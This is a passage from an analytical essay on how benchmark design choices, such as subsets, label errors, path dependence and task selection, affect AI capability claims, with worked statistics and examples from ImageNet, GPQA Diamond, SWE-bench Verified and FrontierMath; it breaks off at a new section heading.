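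The main drawback is the extra computation, since every split requires training the model again. Gorman and Bedrick needed a computing cluster to retrain Flair 20 times.

### ImageNet's validation set becomes its test set

The organisers of ImageNet-1k never published the labels of its test set, so researchers who wanted to score a model themselves usually used the validation images, whose labels are public. They can therefore use the same images to choose a model's settings and to report its accuracy, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Testing models on new images collected by ImageNet's procedure can show how much this has inflated scores.

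Each class has only 50 validation images, so any peculiarity in the sample has a large effect. The organisers collected these images up to three years after the training images, and Kisel and colleagues found that the two sets sometimes show different things. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, but the validation images all show kayaks. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires. A model that recognised only this planetarium would get 68% on the class, and a model with a perfect score would have recognised at most 17 different planetariums.

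Collecting a more varied set of planetarium images would be easy, but Kisel and colleagues point out that new results would then no longer be comparable with old ones.

### Small subsets and the standard error

Developers usually test a finished language model without training it on any part of the benchmark, so they don't need to choose a training split. They still have to choose which questions to ask, and a small set is cheaper to run.

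Researchers who choose their own subset of a benchmark can pick one that flatters their method. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. It reduced the error on each of 20 datasets they had selected from the UCR archive, but it reduced the error by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 datasets in the archive at the time. Agreeing on one subset prevents this, but everyone's results then share that subset's faults.

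One of those faults is imprecision, which is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model has a probability p of answering a question of a certain kind correctly. A single answer, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers has that variance divided by n, and its square root is the standard error:

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model with 90% accuracy on 198 questions,

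SE = sqrt(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021

so the margin is 1.96 × 2.1, or about 4 percentage points either way. The table gives the margins for several test sizes:

| Test | Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy (points) | Margin at 90% (points) | Margin at 95% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±7.0 | ±4.2 | ±3.0 |
| GPQA, main set | 448 | ±4.6 | ±2.8 | ±2.0 |
| MATH-500, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 | ±1.9 |
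| MATH, full test set | 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The formula covers only random sampling error, not wrong answers in the key, questions the model saw in training, or a subset that differs systematically from the questions people care about. How much these problems matter depends on how the subset was chosen.

### MATH-500: a random remainder

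MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. MATH-500 was a by-product of an OpenAI study. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared training a grading model on feedback about each step of a solution with training it only on whether the final answer is right. The researchers had people label about 800,000 steps. As they began to collect labels for several solutions to the same problem, they worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and tested on the other 500, which they had selected at random.

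Random selection is the easiest to defend. Lightman and colleagues showed that the 500 problems had a similar mix of subjects and difficulty to the full test set, so the standard error is a fair guide to how far a subset score might be from the score on all 5,000. Their best method solved 78.2%, with a margin of about 3.6 points. They also tried four ways of combining the grades for individual steps, which scored between 77.4% and 78.2%. They rightly treated these differences as minor, since the range is only four problems.

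Other researchers then adopted the 500 problems as a test in their own right. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), for example, evaluates on MATH500 and credits it to the 2021 paper that introduced MATH. That paper contains no such subset, so a reader who followed the reference would not learn why there are 500 problems. One good reason to keep using the subset is that the other 4,500 problems are now in a public training set, so a model trained on that set would have an unfair advantage on the full test.

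### GPQA Diamond: questions selected by who got them right

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, it was originally intended for experiments on "scalable oversight", the problem of how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. Such experiments need questions that experts can answer but other capable people cannot, even with a search engine.

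The largest version has 546 questions, the main set 448 and Diamond 198. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes Diamond as the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This rule suits the original purpose well because agreement between experts makes the recorded answer more trustworthy, and the non-experts' failure shows that the answer is hard to look up.

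But because of this rule, the human baseline for GPQA as a whole is unlikely to be right for Diamond. *Sanity Checks* gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on GPQA in general, while *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* give the same figures for Diamond. Diamond's questions were chosen because experts answered them correctly and non-experts did not, so experts should score above 65% on them and non-experts below 34%. On the usual comparison, a model that scored 70% on Diamond would appear to beat the experts, when it had only beaten their score on a different selection of questions.

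GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. Its Diamond subset soon became a standard test for leading models, and LabIndex lists it as a component of two widely used composite scores. The best models now score too close together for the test to separate them. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% and 96.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at two settings and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one percentage point is about two questions. Small gaps meant little even when scores were more spread out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a reported score of 86.4%, while Epoch AI, a research group, measured 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

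Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because the questions both get right cancel out, but it doesn't help much here. Suppose two models disagree on six questions and one wins four to two, giving it a one-point lead. If the models were equally good, a result at least that uneven would occur 69% of the time. To reach the usual 5% significance level under the exact version of McNemar's test, a model would have to win at least six to nil, a three-point lead. When the best models all score above 95%, they have little room for such a lead.

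According to LabIndex, an analysis by Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which limits the highest meaningful score to about 95%. If so, models scoring 96% are matching some recorded answers that are wrong or arbitrary. Vals AI, an independent tester, lists the benchmark as archived because scores had saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated in September 2026. This is not a withdrawal by GPQA's makers.

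### SWE-bench Verified: filtered, adopted and abandoned

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

OpenAI made the Verified subset for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous capabilities, which included the ability to complete software tasks autonomously in one of its risk categories. OpenAI was concerned that SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were, because some tasks were impossible. In one, the hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording the model could not have known. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 software developers examined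 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3%. From the rest, it kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and chose others at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o's score with the best available supporting software rose from 16% to 33.2%. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks. Raters estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks (9%) would take a developer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original sample. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

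Developers soon began to report the new score whenever they released a leading model. By early 2026, the record had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed. OpenAI therefore examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults, despite the earlier screening. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had not requested.

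The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are likely to be most common. It still means that about 82 of the 500 tasks were nearly impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved all the others would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The record was therefore less than three points below the highest score a model was likely to reach without luck or prior knowledge of the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create, and advised other developers to do the same.

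The hidden tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of a sample of fixes that passed the tests, written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, does not consider this a fundamental limit on the agents, because they could not revise their work after criticism as a human developer would. But a score of 60% does not mean that a model can write acceptable fixes for 60% of such problems on the first attempt.

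The number of tasks also depends on who runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that work on the group's own computers. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80.0%. If the 16 missing tasks were all among its failures, it would score 82.6% on the remaining 484.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, on July 8, 2026 according to the software company Hyrax (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A pass rate of 80% is still possible because some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and overly strict tests don't necessarily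 reject every correct solution. OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

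## How a first choice becomes the default

A design choice can outlast the reasons for it. Researchers still split the Wall Street Journal corpus into training and test data for part-of-speech taggers at section boundaries that have no linguistic meaning, and ImageNet-1k has had the same list of classes since 2012. Economists have studied similar cases in technical standards, such as keyboard layouts and railway gauges, and much of their explanation also applies to benchmarks.

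### Why a worse standard can win

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the keyboard of an early typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes built in the 1860s. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal typebars would jam less often. Remington took over the machine in 1873 and finished the layout, putting all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. Only about 5,000 of these machines were in the United States at the start of the 1880s, and some rivals without typebars soon offered a more sensible layout. But by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

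David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Three conditions then favoured QWERTY:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typist's training is useful only on a matching keyboard.
- **Economies of scale.** Every new QWERTY typist makes a QWERTY machine more useful to employers, and every new machine makes the training more useful to typists.
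- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted.

An early benchmark can become the default because a score means little without other scores from the same test, each new paper gives later authors another result to compare with, and rerunning older systems on a different test is expensive.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the general case, in which technologies improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient. An earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrates this with an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time. The drivers don't care which side of the road they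 use, but once one side is far enough ahead, everyone joins it, so the fact that a side won doesn't show that it was better.

A small example shows how this can happen to a benchmark. Suppose that a researcher's benefit from using a test is

U = q + c × n

where q is how well the test measures its construct, n the number of earlier papers that report results on it, and c the value of being able to compare with one more paper. Let q be 2 for an old test and 5 for a new, better one, and let c be 0.1 for both.

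| Earlier papers, old test | Earlier papers, new test | Benefit of old test | Benefit of new test | Better choice for the next author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | new |
| 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 | either |
| 50 | 0 | 7 | 5 | old |
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 5 | old |
| 50 | 21 | 7 | 7.1 | new |

Authors would choose the new test if both started together. When the old test has a head start of more than 30 papers, they choose it instead, and each choice adds to its lead. If the 50 earlier papers had all used the new test, it would now be worth 10 to the next author, compared with the 7 that the old test is worth today. A single author cannot make the new test worth more than the old one, but a group that produced 21 papers on it could.

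A test can also become the default because it looks better at first. In one of Arthur's tables, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number. A benchmark that becomes reliable only after many users have reported its faults is like B.

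The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the keyboard story and the theory. They showed that the experiments used to claim the rival Dvorak keyboard was superior were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. They also argued that people who can foresee a better outcome have ways to reach it. For instance, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. On their view, an inferior standard survives only if replacing it would cost more than it is worth. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee the later payoffs, so a choice may be hard to reverse by the time they know better.

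Their objection does show that an old benchmark isn't necessarily a bad one. But their remedy requires an owner who can profit from the better technology, and Arthur's model assumes there is none. This assumption fits many academic benchmarks, whose makers give them away. An author who switches benchmarks also loses comparability with earlier results, while much of the benefit goes to readers who would otherwise have believed a misleading score.

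### From a first score to a fixed design

Benchmark designers have to settle dozens of details before anybody knows whether the test will be widely used. Anyone who then wants to claim an improvement on the score in the first paper has to use the same version of the test.

A new language model can be compared with older ones only on tests that all of them have taken, so developers reuse tests from one release to the next. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reproduces a chart from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper that compares Chinchilla with three older models, GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG, on a wide range of tasks. Developers also condense results into one figure. Johnson's examples from 2022 are OpenAI's InstructGPT, with a single "win rate" against GPT-3, and an Anthropic paper with one accuracy score for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. A few charts don't establish how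 common this practice is, but they show how comparison with an older model constrains the choice of tests for a newer one.

Shared software then makes certain settings the default. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes "black-box" programs that let researchers test an algorithm on a standard dataset with minimal effort. Users may never look at the settings, although differences in procedure can change a score considerably. Feinn's MMLU score for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, came out about 6 points below Meta's.

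FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, limits how many tokens (pieces of text) a model may process per problem. A model that reaches the limit before submitting an answer scores zero on that problem. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models increasingly exceeded the limit, so in November 2025 the group raised it tenfold and reran a selection of strong recent models. Before then, some failures were due to the token limit as well as the difficulty of the mathematics.

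Reviewers and readers also come to expect the benchmark score. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) observed that papers on new algorithms increasingly followed a standard evaluation template. Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, had made a similar complaint in 1992, writing that researchers measured accuracy on the standard datasets from the University of California, Irvine, "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Koch and colleagues cite a more recent complaint that authors need record scores on established benchmarks to get published, and that this discourages new ideas. This is testimony from people in the field, and a count of rejected papers would be stronger evidence. Reviewers also have a good reason to ask for a familiar test, since authors who choose their own datasets can pick ones that flatter their method.

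Once a score affects a model's reputation, developers tune models to it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Tuning need not be deceptive. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traced the ancestry of datasets for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. It found that other datasets reuse MATH 16 times and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 13 times. Even science datasets often trace back to MATH. Both benchmarks include a public training set that developers may legitimately use, but their models then get a lot of practice in one style of problem.

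New datasets also copy the categories of old ones. When ImageNet's organisers created a 200-class task of finding every object in a picture, they kept as many as they could of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, which include sheep, sofas and potted plants. COCO, a 2014 collection of everyday scenes, included all 20 to be compatible with PASCAL VOC. COCO's makers wanted to test whether programs could detect and outline objects, but *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that researchers now also use it widely to evaluate multimodal language models. A list that a few vision researchers had settled on by 2007 therefore still influences which objects people use to test chatbots. The list was sensible and copying it allowed useful comparisons, but every test that copied it risks missing a model's failures on objects outside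 the list.

By this stage, few users think of the categories as a choice. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that people stop noticing a classification once their everyday work depends on it. Branford and Kraft apply the book to benchmarks and quote its remark that a standard has "material force in the world". A company may use a score to decide which model to develop or deploy, even if nobody there knows who chose the labels or why. Branford and Kraft stress that harm can arise without wrongdoing, because each person's decision to use the usual test is defensible on its own.

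Meanwhile, correcting the test has become harder. If the maintainers of an old benchmark fix its answer key, every published score is still based on the old key, and many authors can't rescore their models because they no longer have a working copy. In terms of the example above, the corrected version has a higher q but starts again with n = 0. This helps explain why researchers still report ImageNet accuracy on labels that several teams have shown to be wrong.

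### Many datasets, few of them used

If increasing returns govern the choice of benchmark, research should gather on a few datasets even while people keep making new ones. Koch and colleagues found this pattern in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning research. They analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

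G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers that use dataset i, n the number of datasets in use for the task, and x̄ the mean number of papers per dataset. G is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a G of 0.60. A task with five datasets would reach that figure if 17 papers used one dataset and two used each of the others.

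Koch and colleagues estimated that G rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended somewhat on the statistical model.

A shortage of datasets doesn't explain the concentration. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task. Yet datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for a median of 57.8% of use, and a median of 71.9% in computer vision. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation reported tests on datasets made for that purpose. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use, so a small number of teams' early choices had wide influence.

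Popular datasets may also be better. Koch and colleagues give two other legitimate reasons for concentration on a few datasets. A field needs some concentration to find out whether a benchmark is good, and large datasets are expensive to make and may require data that few organisations can collect, such as medical records. Researchers may also not know about the alternatives. In self-driving research, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) attributes part of the neglect of lesser-known datasets to the difficulty of finding them, with details of their contents and licences scattered across papers, repositories and project pages.

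Comparing datasets of the same age gives some idea of how much a head start matters. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which also used Papers With Code, the top 22% of the language datasets that first had results in 2018 attracted as many papers as all the others from that year. Among language datasets of any age, the top 10% attracted as many as the rest. This greater concentration does not prove lock-in, because older datasets have had more years to collect papers. Age cannot be the only cause of uneven use, though, since use also varied widely among the datasets from 2018.

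### When researchers do switch

Researchers replace benchmarks most readily when the old one becomes too easy. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests from 2018, reduced a model's results to one average score. Within about a year the best models had passed its human baseline, and many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE in 2019. It had harder tasks and more varied kinds of question, but it kept the single average, the public leaderboard and two of the old tasks. One of those tasks used text pairs from the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, which began in 2005.

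MMLU's successors also kept much of its design. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, has up to ten options per question instead of four, but it is still a multiple-choice exam, and more than half of its questions come from MMLU. Fashion-MNIST kept even more of its predecessor's design. Its makers thought that researchers overused MNIST and that it had become too easy, so they replaced the handwritten digits with pictures of clothes. They kept the number of classes, the image size and the number of training and test images so that anyone could switch without rewriting a program.

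The formula for U suggests why these replacements succeeded. When all good systems get nearly the same score, comparing with one more paper tells an author very little. Suppose that c falls from 0.1 to 0.02 for the old test. With 50 earlier papers, its benefit is now

2 + 0.02 × 50 = 3

which is less than the new test's 5, so the new test wins from its first user. Keeping the old format also makes switching cheaper, because people can reuse their software and their habits of reporting. But it means that a field can replace its benchmark several times without reconsidering the format. A test that measures the wrong thing but still separates the leading models has no such built-in moment of replacement.

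FrontierMath is a rarer case, in which the owner, Epoch AI, corrected a benchmark while scores on it still had room to rise. Tier 4, its hardest part, appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, look for suspect problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it thought most of the flags were valid.

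The revised version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all tiers, which is 147 of 350, or 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only

(50 − 19) / 50 = 62%

on the old Tier 4. Some errors were probably less serious, so the real ceiling may have been higher. Still, without the revision, a model's score might have stopped rising for reasons that had nothing to do with its ability, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

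Epoch AI could make this correction because it owns the benchmark and runs many of the models itself. It numbers each version, and when it found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it also corrected the old scores. One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the answers it had saved. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch AI reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Nobody can do this for ImageNet, because hundreds of teams have tested their own models and published the results.

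One drawback of central ownership is that the owner may depend on a company whose models it tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Branford and Kraft criticise OpenAI and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, for keeping the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and for relying on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI's involvement helped reveal errors in the benchmark, but it also gives outsiders a reason to want independent results.

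The revision did not change the answer format. A model still submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks the answer, so the model does not have to submit a proof. From the start, this format has affected what the scores mean. QbitAI reports that when Tier 4 appeared, models had solved only three of its problems, by relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

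Epoch AI changed the format only when it built a separate test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The gap between 3% and 97.6% reflects harder problems as well as a stricter format, so it doesn't measure the effect of requiring a proof. Writing a proof in Lean can add a lot of work. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

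The new test also rests on choices that could have been different. One mathematician, Thomas Bloom, picked the 68 problems as his favourites, and each model gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. In other attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems, which would be a score of 7%. Epoch AI keeps those results separate from the official score and publishes its code, so other people can see the $300 limit and test a different one. But if developers start to report the official score with each new model, they will have to use the same budget and a single attempt to make their results comparable.

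## Which capability claims survive a change of design

Most changes to a benchmark change its scores, which is enough to overturn a level claim. A ranking claim fails only if two models swap ranks, and a threshold claim only if a score crosses the threshold. Researchers have rebuilt, replaced and combined enough benchmarks to give some idea of how often each happens.

### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), measures how well two rankings agree. To calculate it, take every pair of models and check whether the same one leads in both rankings. The pair is concordant if so and discordant if not. With n models and no ties,

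τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. Suppose that five models take an old test and two new versions of it:

| Model | Old test | New version 1 | New version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 68 | 66 |
| B | 78 | 66 | 67 |
| C | 72 | 59 | 60 |
| D | 66 | 52 | 54 |
| E | 65 | 53 | 52 |

The five models form ten pairs, and each new version of the test reverses the order of one pair, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 for both. Every claim about a model's score based on the old test is off by 11 to 14 points on the new versions, but nine of the ten claims about which of two models scores higher still hold. Version 1 swaps the two weakest models, while version 2 swaps the top two and so changes the winner.

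The rank correlation also depends on which models are included. If the top two of 20 models swap places and the rest keep their ranks, Kendall's τ is still (189 − 1)/190 = 0.99. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence about which model is best, which is usually the question in dispute.

### New photographs and new classes

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. They collected new photographs for the same 1,000 classes and had online workers check them. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, ImageNetV2, than on the original, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

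Each point of accuracy that models gained on the old validation images went with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. This suggests that progress did not come from tuning models to the old images, because then the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones.

The size of the drop depended on how Recht and colleagues filtered their candidate images. When they kept the images that the largest share of workers had approved, scores were about two points higher than on the old test. The same pool of photographs could therefore have supported a claim that accuracy had fallen or that it had risen.

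The order was stable because the models all lost similar amounts, between 11 and 14 points. Any lead of more than about 3 points was therefore safe. These classifiers had mostly learned from the same ImageNet training images, so it isn't surprising that new images affected them similarly. Relabelling ImageNet affected a more varied group of models much less evenly, with changes from −0.1 points for a supervised classifier to +10.8 for a multimodal chatbot. A change like that could erase even a ten-point lead between models of different kinds.

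ImageNetV2 kept ImageNet's classes and its rule of one recorded label per image. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed much more in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset of ImageNet's size with deliberately different classes and took the labels from noisy web captions instead of paying people to check them. They trained the main network architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier ones by a similar amount to what it had on ImageNet.

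This is the best evidence against a strong version of the thesis that arbitrary choices distort claims. ImageNet's 120 dog breeds and faulty labels probably did not mislead researchers about which network designs were better. But Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on the new data, so their result applies to network designs, not trained models. It doesn't show which of two trained classifiers will work better on other pictures, or whether either matches human vision.

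### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Developers rarely retrain a large language model to check a ranking, but they do test it on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, so they needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. They assumed that

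score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b a slope that is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the scores.

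A single capability estimate per model accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It also accounted for 85% of the variation, on a logarithmic scale, in METR's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long people need for it) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The median single benchmark accounted for 62%. When Ho and colleagues fitted the scale to 100 random selections of the benchmarks, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, against 0.55 for the full set. The claim that models are improving at about this rate therefore doesn't depend on a few particular tests.

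They also looked for signs that developers tune models to well-known tests, by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the leading edge. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

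That is reassuring, but the test is weak. A benchmark counted as "optimised-for" if any of eight developers had ever reported a result on it, which doesn't show that anyone trained for it. And 0.12 units is small only when measuring progress over years. The leading model at the time, GPT-5, was 0.14 units ahead of the next two, and the top ten were all within about 0.2 units. If one developer had tuned heavily and a close rival had not, the advantage could have swapped their ranks.

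Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their scale, even though the questions would be the same. The single score they give each model also fits some models badly. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

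### When the choice of tasks picks the winner

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores arrive. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Each ranking is correct for its own set of tests, but the second is more useful to someone who wants help with programming. By October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1's index score as 166. This two-point rise was as large as GPT-6 Astra's overall lead, and it suggests that new data or a new fit had changed the score.

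In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated average scores on multi-task benchmarks such as SuperGLUE using different subsets of the tasks, and found that different models ranked first. A method can therefore look like the best of its year partly because of the tasks the benchmark's designers happened to include.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how common such fragile leads are. The study takes pairs of models from ten public leaderboards and applies three checks to the one with the better average:

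- It must win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead must be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its leads on individual tasks.
- Its overall lead must survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

A made-up example shows what these checks add to an average. A leads B by 1.4 points over five tasks, and C leads D by the same amount:

| Task | A's lead over B (points) | C's lead over D (points) |
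|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | −2 | +1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +1.4 | +1.4 |

A loses four of the five tasks, and B would lead if the designer had left out task 1. No selection of these tasks would put D ahead of C. A narrow but consistent lead can therefore be more likely to last than a large one that comes from a single task.

Among up to 20 top models on each leaderboard, the share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% for language models on MMLU to 75% for programs that forecast time series. The forecasting rate rose from 62% to 75% when the same programs were scored on the same data by squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

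These rates probably overstate how often a reasonable change of design would alter a ranking. A lead fails the third check if removing the tasks that most favour the leader would overturn it. On MMLU, those tasks are 11 of the 57 subjects, and a designer who chose subjects for other reasons would be unlikely to leave out exactly those 11. A pair also counts as fragile even if it fails only one of the three checks.

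The differences between models are more informative than the overall rates. On MMLU, fragile pairs were most common among the top ten models and became rarer as Oh widened the comparison to the top 60, where most pairs are further apart in score. Using a sample of seven subjects instead of all 57 changed the rate little, so adding similar questions would not have settled the order of the top models.

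Leaderboards that mix different kinds of model also tended to be less stable. In tests on tables of data, where some methods use decision trees and others use neural networks, 58% to 61% of pairs were fragile. Each kind of method does best on different tables, which may explain the instability. Oh doesn't test this explanation, and the leaderboards also differ in how many datasets they use. But it fits the ImageNet results, in which similar classifiers kept their order on new photographs while relabelling favoured some kinds of model over others. It also fits the results for part-of-speech taggers, whose larger leads held on every random split while one lead of 0.13 points almost vanished.

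Small gaps between similar models may not survive a change of design. *When Benchmarks are Targets* reported that minor changes to the format of MMLU's multiple-choice questions can move a model several places in the rankings.

### Work graded by people

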